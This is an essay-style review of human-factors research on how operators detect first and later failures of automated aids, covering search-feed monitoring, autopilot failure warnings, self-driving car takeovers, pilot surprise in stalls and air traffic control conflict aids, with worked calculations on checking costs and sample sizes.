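*Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the conditions under which people use a very good aid. In the study, 73 people supervised three search feeds for 40 minutes while the researchers recorded their eye movements and their trust in the system. The automation made two errors in that time, one miss and one false alarm.

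Only 34% of the participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. With 73 people, each figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, so the true detection rate for the miss could be anywhere from about 23% to 45%. Even 45% would be poor, because supervising the feeds was the participants' only task.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found a similar gap between the two kinds of error. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues reported that people overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. In the 2021 experiment the ratio was 2 (66% against 33%). A false alarm puts a claim on the screen that the operator can compare with the picture, but a miss gives no signal, so the operator has to find the object without help.

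Differences between the two jobs may explain why this rate is so low when people who only had to monitor did very well in the 1993 study. A supervisor of three feeds has no manual task but still has to choose which feed to watch. A missing report on a search feed may also be harder to recognise than an engine malfunction.

### Did they look at it?

Eye tracking in the 2021 experiment showed that people who caught the false alarm scanned in a more complex pattern during the two minutes around it than people who missed it. Those who detected the failures also looked at the centre feed for longer and moved their eyes to it more often.

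The attention explanation predicts this, but the timing allows another interpretation. The two-minute window for the scan patterns was centred on the failure, so half of it came afterwards. Someone who notices something odd will naturally look around to check it, so part of the more complex scanning could be a result of detection rather than its cause. Scanning in the minute before the failure would be a less ambiguous predictor, since nobody could yet have seen anything wrong.

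Average looking times also do not distinguish between two ways of missing a failure. A person may never look at the feed while the evidence is there, or may look straight at it without realising that the automation should have reported something. The N-SEEV model cannot represent the second case because it counts an event as noticed once the gaze reaches it.

In other tasks, people do sometimes look at something and fail to see it. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) reviews such errors, from a driver overlooking a cyclist at a junction to a specialist missing something in a medical image, and argues that they come from processes that serve people well most of the time. The conference abstract *Fixated but Failed to See* reports that in visual search experiments, the chance that someone looks directly at a target and still does not report it ranges from 2% to 34%, depending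 on how salient the target is, how often it occurs and how precisely the searcher knows what to look for.

These figures allow a rough guess about the 66% who overlooked the automation's miss. Suppose that a share f of the participants looked at the evidence and that a share e of those did not recognise it. The detection rate is then

f × (1 − e) = 0.34

If e is 2%, f is about 35%, and almost everyone who missed the failure never looked at it. If e is 34%, f is about 52%, and roughly a quarter of those who missed the failure had looked at it. Never looking would be the main cause in both cases. But this guess relies on values of e from search tasks, in which people know they are looking for a target. Someone who supervises a nearly perfect aid is mostly confirming that all is well, and may fail to recognise an error much more often. If e were above 50%, failure to recognise the error would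 be a serious alternative to the attention explanation.

If operators do not look, a designer can move the display or change the workload. If they look but see nothing wrong, more looking will help only a little, so the designer needs to make the error easier to recognise.

### When not looking is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). They also argued that checking a reliable aid only rarely can be the best strategy, so a missed signal does not by itself prove complacency.

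A small calculation shows how far this argument can go. Let c be the cost of one look at the aid, meaning whatever the operator's other tasks lose in that time. Let L be the loss from missing a failure, and p the chance that a given look will reveal a failure. A look is worth its cost if

p × L > c

Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each look at an aid and 50 points for each missed failure. A look is worthwhile if the chance of finding a failure is above 1 in 50. If an aid is failing on one look in 20, each look prevents an average loss of 2.5 points, so the aid is worth checking every time. If it is failing on only one look in 200, the average loss prevented is a quarter of a point, which is less than the point lost by looking. An operator who wants the highest score will therefore never check the second aid and will miss all its failures, but it would be unfair to call that operator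 complacent.

Operators do not know p and have to estimate it from what they have seen. By mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's simple rule, the estimated chance of a failure after n looks that found none is 1/(n + 2). The estimate falls to 1 in 50 after 48 clean looks, and with the same points, a sensible operator turns to other work from then on. (This calculation ignores what each look teaches the operator about the aid, which would justify some extra looks.) On this account, a long run of good performance should lead people to stop checking, so they will be looking elsewhere when the first failure comes.

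The argument is strong against laboratory studies. A participant who misses a simulated engine malfunction loses very little, but sees the effect of neglecting the tracking task within seconds. The argument is weaker in a cockpit. If L is a million times c, checking is worthwhile even when only one look in 500,000 would find a failure, and a crew that ignores the autopilot for several minutes is probably checking too little.

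Researchers have mostly not made the measurement that would settle the matter. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on people's tendency toward complacency, observes that researchers often count a missed or very late detection as complacency. That leaves out how much checking was warranted, the part of the definition that Moray and Inagaki emphasize.

The 2019 experiment by Foroughi and colleagues comes closer to having such a standard. Its 96 participants monitored three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, under low and high workload. If each display had the same number of chances to fail, the least reliable one would produce 60% of all failures and the most reliable one 10%. A participant who knew this and lost the same amount from a failure on any display should spend far more time watching the least reliable one.

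The participants instead spread their attention about equally over the three displays throughout the experiment, and they detected failures at about the same rate on each. Relative to how often each aid failed, they watched the best display too much and the worst too little, so any complacency was toward the aid that failed on three occasions in ten. The researchers take this as support for "system-wide trust", in which a person forms one attitude to a whole set of aids instead of judging each separately. Another possible explanation is that the participants had not worked out which aids were more reliable.

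High workload reduced detection in that experiment, as the attention explanation predicts. But the even spread of gaze counts against the claim that people look less at more reliable aids, and seems to conflict with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring worsens as reliability rises. The range of reliability may explain part of the conflict. An aid that is 95% reliable still fails once in 20 occasions, often enough to remind people that it can, while Bailey and Scerbo were interested in aids much closer to perfect. System-wide trust may also matter, since people might check a very good display more when it is beside a bad one than when everything on the workstation is very good. An experiment that gave each person three equally reliable displays, at 95% for one group and 99.9% for another, would help decide between these explanations.

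### A first failure without a second

None of this measures the first-failure effect. Molloy and Parasuraman showed that people detect a single failure poorly, but their participants saw no later failure to compare it with. The low detection rate could mean that the first failure is especially hard to catch, or that any failure of this aid is hard to catch. The 2021 experiment had two failures, but one was a miss and the other a false alarm, so the difference between 34% and 67% reflects the type of error at least as much as anything the participants had learned.

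In that experiment, trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among people who did not. An overlooked failure looks to the operator like one more success. This complicates any later comparison. The two-thirds of participants who did not catch the automation's miss would have had no reason to expect another, so the next one would still have been a black swan to them, although a researcher who sorts events by order would call it gray.

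Sorting failures by order can therefore hide a large effect. Suppose that 34% of people notice the first failure, that noticing it raises their chance of catching the next one to 80%, and that everyone else's chance stays at 34%. Overall detection of the second failure is then about 50%. The rate rises by 46 points among people who noticed the first failure, but by only 16 points in the whole group.

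Looking only at the people who noticed the first failure does not solve the problem, because they were probably better monitors to begin with and might have caught the second one anyway. An experimenter can avoid this by pointing out the first failure to everyone once it is over. But participants would then have both experienced a failure and been told about it. To find out which made them more careful, the experimenter would need another group who are only told that the aid can fail.

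## Warning signals, and the cost of surprise after a failure is noticed

Many of the failures that people overlooked in the monitoring experiments were inconspicuous, such as a search aid's failure to report an object. An operator who expects no trouble might still notice a failure that shakes the control column or lights a red lamp. The SEEV model implies this because it adds salience to expectancy, so a salient enough signal can make up for an expectancy of zero. Designers could therefore deal with black swans by making every failure conspicuous, but only if they can attach a signal to every failure and if surprise makes failures harder only to notice, not to respond to.

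### An autopilot that stops steering

*Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968) examined how much warning a pilot needs when landing without a view outside. In the spring of 1967, 18 pilots flew 702 landing approaches in a Boeing 707-720B simulator with frosted windows, while researchers made the autopilot and the instruments fail.

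The autopilot failed in two main ways. In a passive failure, it stopped responding in pitch or roll, and the aircraft flew on much as before until errors built up. In a "softover" failure, it slowly moved the controls, tilting the nose or the wings by roughly a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots had 30 seconds to spot each failure, and they missed 39 of 216 passive failures (18%) but only 5 of 216 softover failures (2%).

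Each pilot flew a third of the approaches with no warning of these failures. On another third, a caution light came on above the captain's main flight instrument. On the rest, the light came on with a panel that showed whether pitch or roll had failed. The simulated warning system made no mistakes and took 5 seconds to react.

| Warning | Passive failures missed | Mean response time | Softover failures missed | Mean response time |
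|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 72 (29%) | 15.7 s | 2 of 72 (3%) | 7.2 s |
| Caution light | 16 of 72 (22%) | 14.3 s | 2 of 72 (3%) | 6.8 s |
| Caution light and panel | 2 of 72 (3%) | 8.4 s | 1 of 72 (1%) | 7.2 s |

The caution light alone helped surprisingly little. Misses fell from 21 to 16, but this could easily be due to chance, or to practice, since the pilots always flew the approaches without warnings first. With the light, they were slightly more likely to misdiagnose passive failures or report ones that had not happened (8 times versus 5). Vreuls and colleagues suspected that the pilots were guessing.

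The panel made a much larger difference, and practice cannot easily explain it, because half of the pilots used the panel before the light alone and half used it afterwards. Response time included naming the failed axis and disconnecting it. Excluding the warning system's 5 seconds, pilots took about 9 seconds with the light alone and about 3 seconds with the light and the panel. Pilots who had only the light presumably spent most of the extra time finding out what was wrong. On an approach, a slower response means a greater loss of height. With the light alone, the aircraft descended an average of 144 feet between a passive failure and the pilot's response, compared with 80 feet with the panel. These failures began no more than 450 feet above the ground.

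None of these failures was a black swan, because the pilots had practised every kind beforehand. Something also failed on every approach, which Vreuls and colleagues say the pilots must have realised very early. They still missed 29% of passive failures when they had no warning, so expecting a failure is evidently not enough when there is so little to see. The experiment can't show whether the panel would have worked as well for a pilot who had never considered that the autopilot might fail.

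Vreuls and colleagues also tested whether pilots would notice a light that failed to come on. At 50 feet, the autopilot should have begun the flare, in which the aircraft raises its nose to soften the landing, and the light should have come on. On 54 approaches neither happened, and pilots failed to notice 37 times (69%). The aircraft touched down at an average sink rate of 464 feet per minute, well above the researchers' limit of 360 for a successful landing. Pilots also frequently missed a second failure if the first had left them flying pitch or roll by hand, which gave them more to do, even though the first failure had just reminded them that equipment can fail.

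Later experiments also found that responses depend on how visible a failure is. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, reports response times from Beringer and Harris's 1997 study of 24 pilots. When the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second, the pilots took 1.1 to 4.9 seconds to respond. When the attitude indicator drifted slowly, they took 12.7 to 263 seconds.

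### Failures without a warning

A car that steers itself may give no warning when it loses the lane, because the same fault can disable the software that should give the warning. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied how people catch such failures.

Twenty staff and students of the University of Leeds supervised a self-driving car in a driving simulator as it rounded a bend at about 18 miles per hour. Several seconds into each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant error to the steering, and the car drifted towards the edge of the road. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers defined a failure's severity as the time T the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. Four severities, with T between 2.2 and 9.6 seconds, recurred throughout the experiment,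 and the researchers mixed in 24 others, with T as long as 19.5 seconds. Each participant completed 192 trials, half of them while also listening for target letters in a stream of spoken letters.

Drivers did well. The car left the road on only 9 occasions, or 0.25% of trials. On average, the time they had left when they took over followed a straight line:

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × T

In the most severe of the recurring failures, the driver responded after 1.1 seconds and had another 1.1 seconds left. In the mildest, the driver responded after 5.8 seconds and had 3.8 left. Drivers therefore responded more slowly to subtle failures but still had more time left when they did. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may respond to accumulated error, so that a small drift over a long time counts as much as a large one over a short time. The listening task reduced the time left by about 0.1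 seconds.

These drivers had good reason to be alert, since the steering went wrong on every trial. Mole and colleagues warn that repeating a few failures makes them predictable, so they mixed the severities. This hid when and how badly the car would drift, but participants could still learn that it would drift every time.

In earlier studies of cars that ask the driver to take over, drivers who faced an unpredictable request were about 1 second slower than those who had already experienced one. To estimate what a real surprise might add, Mole and colleagues added this second to their model for two bends where the car stops turning and goes straight on. It would cross the edge of its lane after 1.6 seconds on the rural road and 2.7 seconds on the motorway. With the extra second, the model predicts that more than 75% of such failures end outside the lane. Without it, the figure is 1.3% for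 a failure with T at 2 seconds.

The rise is so steep because drivers have little time to spare. On the rural bend, the formula gives them an average of 0.9 seconds, and one more second of delay uses that up. On the motorway, the same delay cuts 1.3 seconds to 0.3, less than the half second that the researchers treat as the point of no return. The 75% is a rough figure, because the extra second comes from studies in which the car asked for help and the rural bend is more severe than any failure in the experiment. It does show that a 1-second delay can decide the outcome on a road.

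In this experiment, a failure that was hard to see was also slow to do harm, so low salience was not especially dangerous. With an autopilot, a failure can be hard to see and still be dangerous, because the autopilot compensates for the fault until it no longer can. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), 20 airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft while ice gradually made its elevator less effective, so that the nose tended to rise. When the autopilot was on, it kept the nose down by pushing the control column further and further forward. After 92 seconds the column could go no further, and the aircraft stalled (its wings lost lift) unless the pilot intervened.

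With the autopilot on, 8 of the 20 pilots noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall. When they flew by hand, 2 of the 20 noticed that late, apparently because they had been correcting for the ice without realizing it. No instrument showed the problem directly, but the control column's movement was a strong cue for anyone touching it. During the automated flight, 2 of the 13 pilots with their hands on the column noticed only at the stall, compared with 6 of the 7 whose hands were off it. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more watchful ones may have been holding the column, but touch probably also explains part of a difference this large. In a comparison flight with a gradual engine failure, which did show on an engine gauge, every pilot using the autopilot noticed the problem within 39 seconds.

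### An aid that gets slightly worse

Some aids decline without any identifiable moment of failure. If an inspection aid goes from being right nine times in ten to eight, no single error reveals the change, because the aid was already making errors. In *Can humans timely and accurately perceive silent failures in automated decision aids?* (2026), Cheng Tan, Xiaodong Xu and Liang Ma tested whether people notice such a decline. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was either 75% or 90% reliable during training. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked each of the aid's judgments and pressed a button when they decided it had become worse.

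They reported larger drops sooner and more accurately. When the aid had started at 90%, their reports came later but were more often right.

In a follow-up, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed these data to estimate how large a drop must be before there is a 50% chance that someone has reported it. After 40 trials the answer was about 10 points for either aid. After 100 trials it was 2.5 points for the aid that had started at 75% and 4.6 for the one that had started at 90%. (The estimates after 20 trials, 16 to 18 points, lie beyond the largest drop in the experiment and mean little.)

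It would be easy to conclude that a good record blinds people to decline, but the false reports point the other way. The published coefficients give the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end of the 100 trials:

| Aid's reliability in training | No drop | Drop of 5 points | Drop of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

People with the weaker aid reported a small drop more often, but nearly a third of them would also have reported a drop when there was none. People with the better aid were more reluctant to report a drop but better at telling a real one from none. This is partly because a fall from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors per 100 trials by half, from 10 to 15, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it by only a fifth, from 25 to 30.

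In this task, a good record made people demand more evidence without making them worse at using it. This is more encouraging than the monitoring experiments would suggest, but the participants had been told to watch for a decline and to check every output. Someone who had stopped checking a good aid would not have seen the additional errors.

### A stall at the wrong moment

Stalls are highly conspicuous to pilots. In many aircraft, a stick-shaker vibrates the control column as a stall approaches. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, used a simulator with a stick-shaker to test whether pilots handle a stall worse when they don't expect it.

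Twenty airline pilots learned a recovery procedure and practised it on eight upsets, four of them stalls. They then faced the same stall twice. In one condition, the experimenter told them it would happen when they crossed a landmark. In the other, the pilots believed the stall exercises were over and they were about to judge how well the simulator reproduced illusions of movement. The stall came about 5 seconds before the landmark. Half of the pilots had the announced stall first.

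| Part of the procedure | Pilots who met the criterion, announced stall | Pilots who met the criterion, surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the automatic throttle before moving the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Avoid or quickly end stall warnings, and prevent later ones | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

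Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria in the surprise condition, and none met more. The average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Surprise worsened the pilots' technique, but they all recovered without a dramatic loss of height.

Distraction may explain part of this effect of surprise. As the surprise stall began, the experimenter asked the pilot for a rating on a sickness scale displayed beside the throttle levers, which took the pilot's eyes off the instruments. That alone could account for much of the 2-second delay. It may also have affected the pilots' first action, because one wing drops in this stall if the pilot does not respond quickly. A pilot who levels the wings while pushing the nose down fails the second criterion, as at least one did. Distraction is a less convincing explanation for the neglect of the trim, which a pilot could use at any time during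 the recovery.

This stall was at most a gray swan under the rule that sorts events by their order, because every pilot had recovered from several stalls shortly beforehand and half had just experienced the identical stall. The researchers found no significant difference between the two orders, although with only ten pilots in each group they could have missed a moderate one. A pilot can know that an aircraft may stall, and have practised the recovery that day, but still not expect a stall at a particular moment.

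Landman and colleagues distinguish startle, a bodily reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, from surprise, a mismatch between new information and what a person believed. A loud bang can startle someone who knew it was coming, and a slowly developing fault can surprise someone without startling them. Startle brings a rush of stress, which can impair thinking and the control of movement. A surprised pilot has to work out what is happening, because events no longer fit the "frame" (the understanding of the situation that organises the pilot's knowledge and procedures), and finding a better one takes effort. One pilot in the experiment recalled having had a different "mental image" of the task and having to switch.

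The pilots' ratings suggest that surprise was the larger factor. On a scale from 0 to 10, average surprise rose from 1.4 for the announced stall to 8.4 for the unannounced one, while startle rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety did not differ reliably, and heart rate rose by about 14 beats per minute in both stalls. The ratings are only moderately good evidence, because the pilots gave them after both stalls, when they knew what the experiment was about.

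If the mismatch causes most of the harm, a louder alarm will not help much once the pilot has noticed the problem, and it might even startle the pilot. Landman and colleagues cite a simulator study by Martin and colleagues (2016) in which pilots responded more slowly to an event when a startling stimulus accompanied it.

NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams compared expected and unexpected emergencies in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). According to the press account *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), pilots in several recent fatal crashes had not applied what they had learned in training, and the researchers wanted to know whether the training was at fault. They tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on abnormal events, presented either as in training or in an unfamiliar way.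 According to Landman and colleagues, pilots responded more slowly to the unexpected events and had substantial difficulty applying the procedures they had learned.

This supports the result for stalls, with pilots of a different aircraft and without relying on the sickness scale. But Casner and his colleagues did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. An unfamiliar presentation can also make an event harder to recognise, even for a pilot who expects something to go wrong. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more persuasive than either study alone.

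### Varying the signal and the expectation together

A good signal can apparently remove most misses, and one that identifies the fault can also shorten the diagnosis. There is much weaker evidence that a signal can make a surprised operator act like a forewarned one. A panel can identify only the faults its designer foresaw. The panel in the 1968 study also never gave a false alarm, whereas a real one would. Vreuls and colleagues point out that pilots are likely to treat warnings as less urgent if many are false.

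These experiments don show how far a signal can make up for a lack of expectation, because none of them varied both. The pilots in 1967 had three levels of warning, but they all expected failures. Landman and colleagues varied what pilots expected but kept the stall the same. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) varied both the salience of an aid's errors and people's exposure to the aid, but it examined how well people estimated the aid's reliability, not how well they caught and handled a first failure.

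A direct test would need four groups, two with a weak signal and two with a strong one. The experimenter would tell one group in each pair beforehand that the aid can fail. Each participant would face a single failure, and the experimenter would score detection and the first action separately. If salience can fully replace expectation, the forewarned and unwarned groups should do equally well on both scores when the signal is strong. If Landman and colleagues are right about surprise, these two groups should detect the failure equally well, but the unwarned group should take the wrong first action more often.

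Suppose that forewarning raises the share of correct first actions by 30 percentage points when the signal is weak and not at all when it is strong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, such an experiment would need roughly 50 to 90 people in each group, or at least 200 in all. The pilot experiments described here had about 20 people each.

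## Controllers told that the aid may fail

Researchers at the University of Western Australia varied what they told participants about the reliability of an aid in a simplified air traffic control task. They wanted to separate what people expect of an aid from what they have seen it do.

### Keeping aircraft apart

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) describe the group's simulation in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. A map shows a sector of airspace with about eight aircraft at a time, each flying a fixed path at a constant speed and height. The participant accepts aircraft as they arrive, hands them off as they leave, and watches for conflicts, which are pairs that will come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. To resolve a conflict, the participant selects both aircraft, and one of them climbs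 1,000 feet. If nobody intervenes, an alarm sounds once the two are too close.

Conflicts are hard to see because they depend on where the aircraft will be later. Suppose two aircraft at the same height fly at 510 knots along paths that cross at right angles. They will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other if they reach the crossing less than about 50 seconds apart. (An aircraft covers about 7.1 nautical miles in that time, and the closest approach is that distance divided by √2.) A line in front of each aircraft shows only its next 20 seconds of flight, so the participant has to extend both paths mentally and compare arrival times. The simulation also contains near-misses, which are pairs that narrowly avoid a conflict but look much like one.

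When the participant accepts the second aircraft of a conflicting pair, the aid automatically sends one of the two to a new altitude and logs the change. If the aid misses the conflict, it does neither, and the pair looks like ordinary traffic until the alarm goes off.

### One missed conflict

In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) had people control simulated traffic either by hand or with an aid that detected and resolved conflicts. The aid missed one conflict and handled all the others. Instructions led some participants to expect the same reliability throughout and others to expect it to vary. The researchers timed the missed conflict to come when expected reliability was high for some participants and low for others.

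People detected the failure better when they expected the aid to have low reliability. For all of them, it was the aid's first failure after a faultless run, so the difference cannot come from having experienced more failures. This is much cleaner evidence for the role of expectation than the pooled pilot studies provide, because those studies used highway displays unevenly.

However, the instruction may have done more than change beliefs. Participants who hear that the aid is currently less reliable may take this as a hint to check it more often, whatever they privately think of it. Participants trusted the aid more when they expected high reliability, which is some evidence that their beliefs changed, but a wish to please the experimenter could affect trust ratings too. A supervisor who wants a controller to catch the failure does not need to know which explanation is right.

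Trust also rose with time on the task until the failure came. It would be easy to read this as people forgetting what they had been told, but a person who believed the instruction and kept learning would do the same. Suppose that someone hears that an aid misses one conflict in ten, and gives this as much weight as having watched it handle 20 conflicts and miss two. After n further conflicts without a miss, the estimated chance of a miss is

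2 / (20 + n)

The estimate falls to 1 in 20 after 20 conflicts without an error and to 1 in 40 after 60. A warning at the start of a job would therefore have less effect as the aid keeps working, even on a sensible operator. A warning about particular conditions should last longer, because a clean record in good conditions is weak evidence of how the aid will perform in bad ones.

The workload results fit less well with the attention explanation, in which operators stop checking a good aid so that they can get on with other work. Participants reported less workload with the aid, but they did no better at the tasks it left to them, and they felt more disengaged. Perhaps they did not use the spare capacity. They may also have had little room to improve. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, participants accepted and handed off almost every aircraft correctly. If the 2023 task was as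 easy, paying more attention to it would hardly have raised their accuracy.

### A first failure that people half expect

The missed conflict was a black swan for everyone under the rule that sorts events by order, and also under the rule based on personal history, because nobody had seen this aid fail. Yet the people who expected low reliability anticipated a failure to some degree and were better at catching it. Order is therefore a poor measure of how surprising a failure is when the experimenter has talked about reliability beforehand.

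Experimenters often warn participants that the aid may fail. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants used an aid that recommended plans for uncrewed vehicles. Those with the 90% reliable version were told that it was "not perfect" and might occasionally be wrong, and those with the 65% version were told that errors might be fairly common. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* introduced an aid for finding mines in sonar images by showing participants examples of its correct answers, a miss and a false alarm. The first error that these participants met on their own can't have been a complete surprise. Comparing first and later failures in such experiments will therefore probably understate what happens to someone who has never considered that the aid could fail.

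Hooey and colleagues recommended forewarning pilots, but had little evidence that being told about a hazard is enough. Bowden and colleagues show that telling people can help, but not how much of the first-failure effect it would remove, since their study had no second failure to compare with the first. They also compared people who expected more reliability with people who expected less, and that difference may be smaller than the one between a warned operator and an unsuspecting one.

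I expect the effect to be weaker in a real control room, more because of the warning than because of the people.

 

Operators seldom hear in advance when an aid will be least reliable. Bowden and colleagues argue that operators form expectations about this from context, as a driver might learn that lane-keeping works poorly when snow hides the markings. That seems right, but such expectations are vaguer than an experimenter's instructions and sometimes wrong. A wrong expectation could do harm, because a driver who believes that the aid is unreliable only in snow may check it less on a clear day. Briefings also cannot cover failures that nobody foresaw.

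The simulation suits novices. Griffiths and colleagues tested 204 undergraduates in three half-hour scenarios, after about an hour of instruction and practice, and call for further studies with experts in realistic settings. Experts should notice an unresolved conflict sooner, but they may also have watched an aid succeed for years. A 90-minute session provides little evidence of how long a warning would affect people with that experience.

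### A simpler aid beside a more powerful one

People can also form expectations from a second aid on the same screen. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) combined two aids with different degrees of automation, meaning how much of the work an aid does. The simpler aid highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left the participant to resolve the conflicts, while the more powerful one resolved conflicts itself. Each of the 192 participants experienced one failure.

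| Aids provided | What failed | Miss rate compared with the resolving aid alone |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving aid | Resolving aid | (baseline) |
| Both | Resolving aid only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting aid | Highlighting aid | 42 points higher |

People whose highlighting still worked caught the resolving aid's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had no highlighting. The 8-point reduction in misses is less certain, because it amounts to about four people out of 48 if the four groups were equal in size.

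The 42-point increase is far too large to be due to chance. Since the baseline cannot have been below 8%, the increase also means that at least half of the people who had only the highlighting aid missed its failure. Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. A pair without a highlight looked safe, so people had a reason not to examine it. Unlike the instructions in the 2023 experiment, which affected when people expected trouble, the highlighting affected where they expected it.

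Experience with failures may weaken this reliance. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, each aid failed six times. People with the highlighting aid resolved the conflicts it missed faster than people with the resolving aid did, and no less accurately. Perhaps they had learned to check pairs that weren't highlighted. But all the participants had first spent an hour judging conflicts by hand, which could explain the result just as well.

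Whether a designer should add the highlighting depends on how often the two aids fail together. Let q be the share of the resolving aid's failures in which the highlighting fails too. Compared with the resolving aid alone, the miss rate changes by

−8 × (1 − q) + 15 × q = 23q − 8 percentage points

Highlighting reduces misses if q is below about 35%. The exact figure is very uncertain because the groups were small, but a limit like this matters for real systems because two aids that use the same radar data may well fail at the same moment. The operator then has two reasons to think that all is well.

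A checking tool works differently, since the operator decides when to use it. Bowden, Long and Loft discuss such tools in *Reducing the Costs of Automation Failure by Providing Voluntary Automation Checking Tools* (2024). A tool of this kind makes each look easier. If it cut the penalty for a look in the earlier points example from 1 point to a tenth of a point, checking would be worthwhile down to a 1 in 500 chance of finding a failure, and a sensible operator would keep checking through 498 looks that found no failure, instead of 48. But someone who thinks failure is impossible has no reason to use the tool, however easy it is.

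### Rare events, described and experienced

People treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it, according to gambling experiments reviewed by Hertwig and Erev (2009) in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*. Some participants read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while others press buttons on a screen to see what each one pays. Those who read the description tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while those who press buttons tend to choose as if such outcomes were less likely than they are.

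Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, describe a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The average losses are almost equal, at 3 and 3.2. Most people who read the odds accept the certain loss, while most who learn from experience take the gamble. For events with a probability of 5% or less, the share of people making a given choice differs by an average of 13.3 percentage points between the two ways of learning.

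Small samples account for part of this gap. When people can press the buttons as often as they like before choosing, they typically stop after 11 to 19 presses. In 15 draws, there is a 21% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%, and a 55% chance of seeing it at most once. But Hertwig and Erev report that the gap shrank but remained when people drew 50 or 100 times. People also do not simply underestimate how often rare outcomes occur, since their estimates for the ones they have seen are fairly accurate or a little too high.

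Operators may instead decide whether to check an aid by recalling a few similar occasions. In one competition, the models that best predicted choices from experience assumed that people recall about five. If an aid fails once in 20 uses, an operator who recalls five uses will remember only successes 77% of the time. That operator could state the failure rate correctly and still behave as if it were zero.

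Operators with a new aid often have both a description of it and growing experience with it. According to Hertwig and Wulff, a warning carries more weight at the start than after a run of safe experiences, and experience often overrides description. If this holds for aids, a warning about possible failures works best before operators first use the aid. Participants in a short experiment who have just read their instructions are therefore close to the best case for a warning to have an effect.

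Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) tested the gap with an automated aid in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. Participants identified phishing emails with the help of a detection system. The researchers varied the system's reliability, whether participants received a description of that reliability, and whether they got feedback. Feedback brought both reported trust and trust shown in behavior closer to the system's real reliability. The description raised only reported trust. The system's errors were common, so the study does not show how people would respond to a first failure after hundreds of successes.

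The description changed attitudes but not behaviour, which seems to conflict with the 2023 air traffic experiment, where instructions improved detection. This may be because an overall reliability figure does not help people decide which email to examine, whereas a warning about a particular period lets them know when to look. The tasks also differ a great deal. A person judging emails sees each one and must decide about it, while a controller can fail to examine a pair of aircraft at all.

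Experience does not always change behaviour either. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback on an unhelpful assistant and rated its reliability at only 2.5 on a 7-point scale, yet they followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Trust can also recover after a failure. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that drivers in a simulator lost some trust in an automated car immediately after it failed, but fully regained it as they drove on.

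## Meeting the same kind of failure a second time

If trust can recover within a single drive, one failure may not prepare an operator for the next. Researchers have tested this by giving the same people two failures and by comparing people who have already experienced one with people who have not. The studies involved runway incursions, emergency brakes and self-driving cars, and their results differ widely. An earlier failure seems to help most when it resembles the later one.

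### Two landings at Louisville

*Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment* (Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) reported a NASA experiment in which 60 non-pilots completed the last five minutes of a simulated landing twice. One group flew by hand, another steered while the automation controlled the speed, and a third only monitored the automation.

Each landing ended with a runway incursion, meaning that something entered the runway or the airspace just above it when both should have been clear. On the first landing, an orange and white truck drove onto the runway about 10 seconds before touchdown. On the second, a small red and white plane flew across the runway. The screens went blank just before touchdown, and participants then answered questions about what they had seen.

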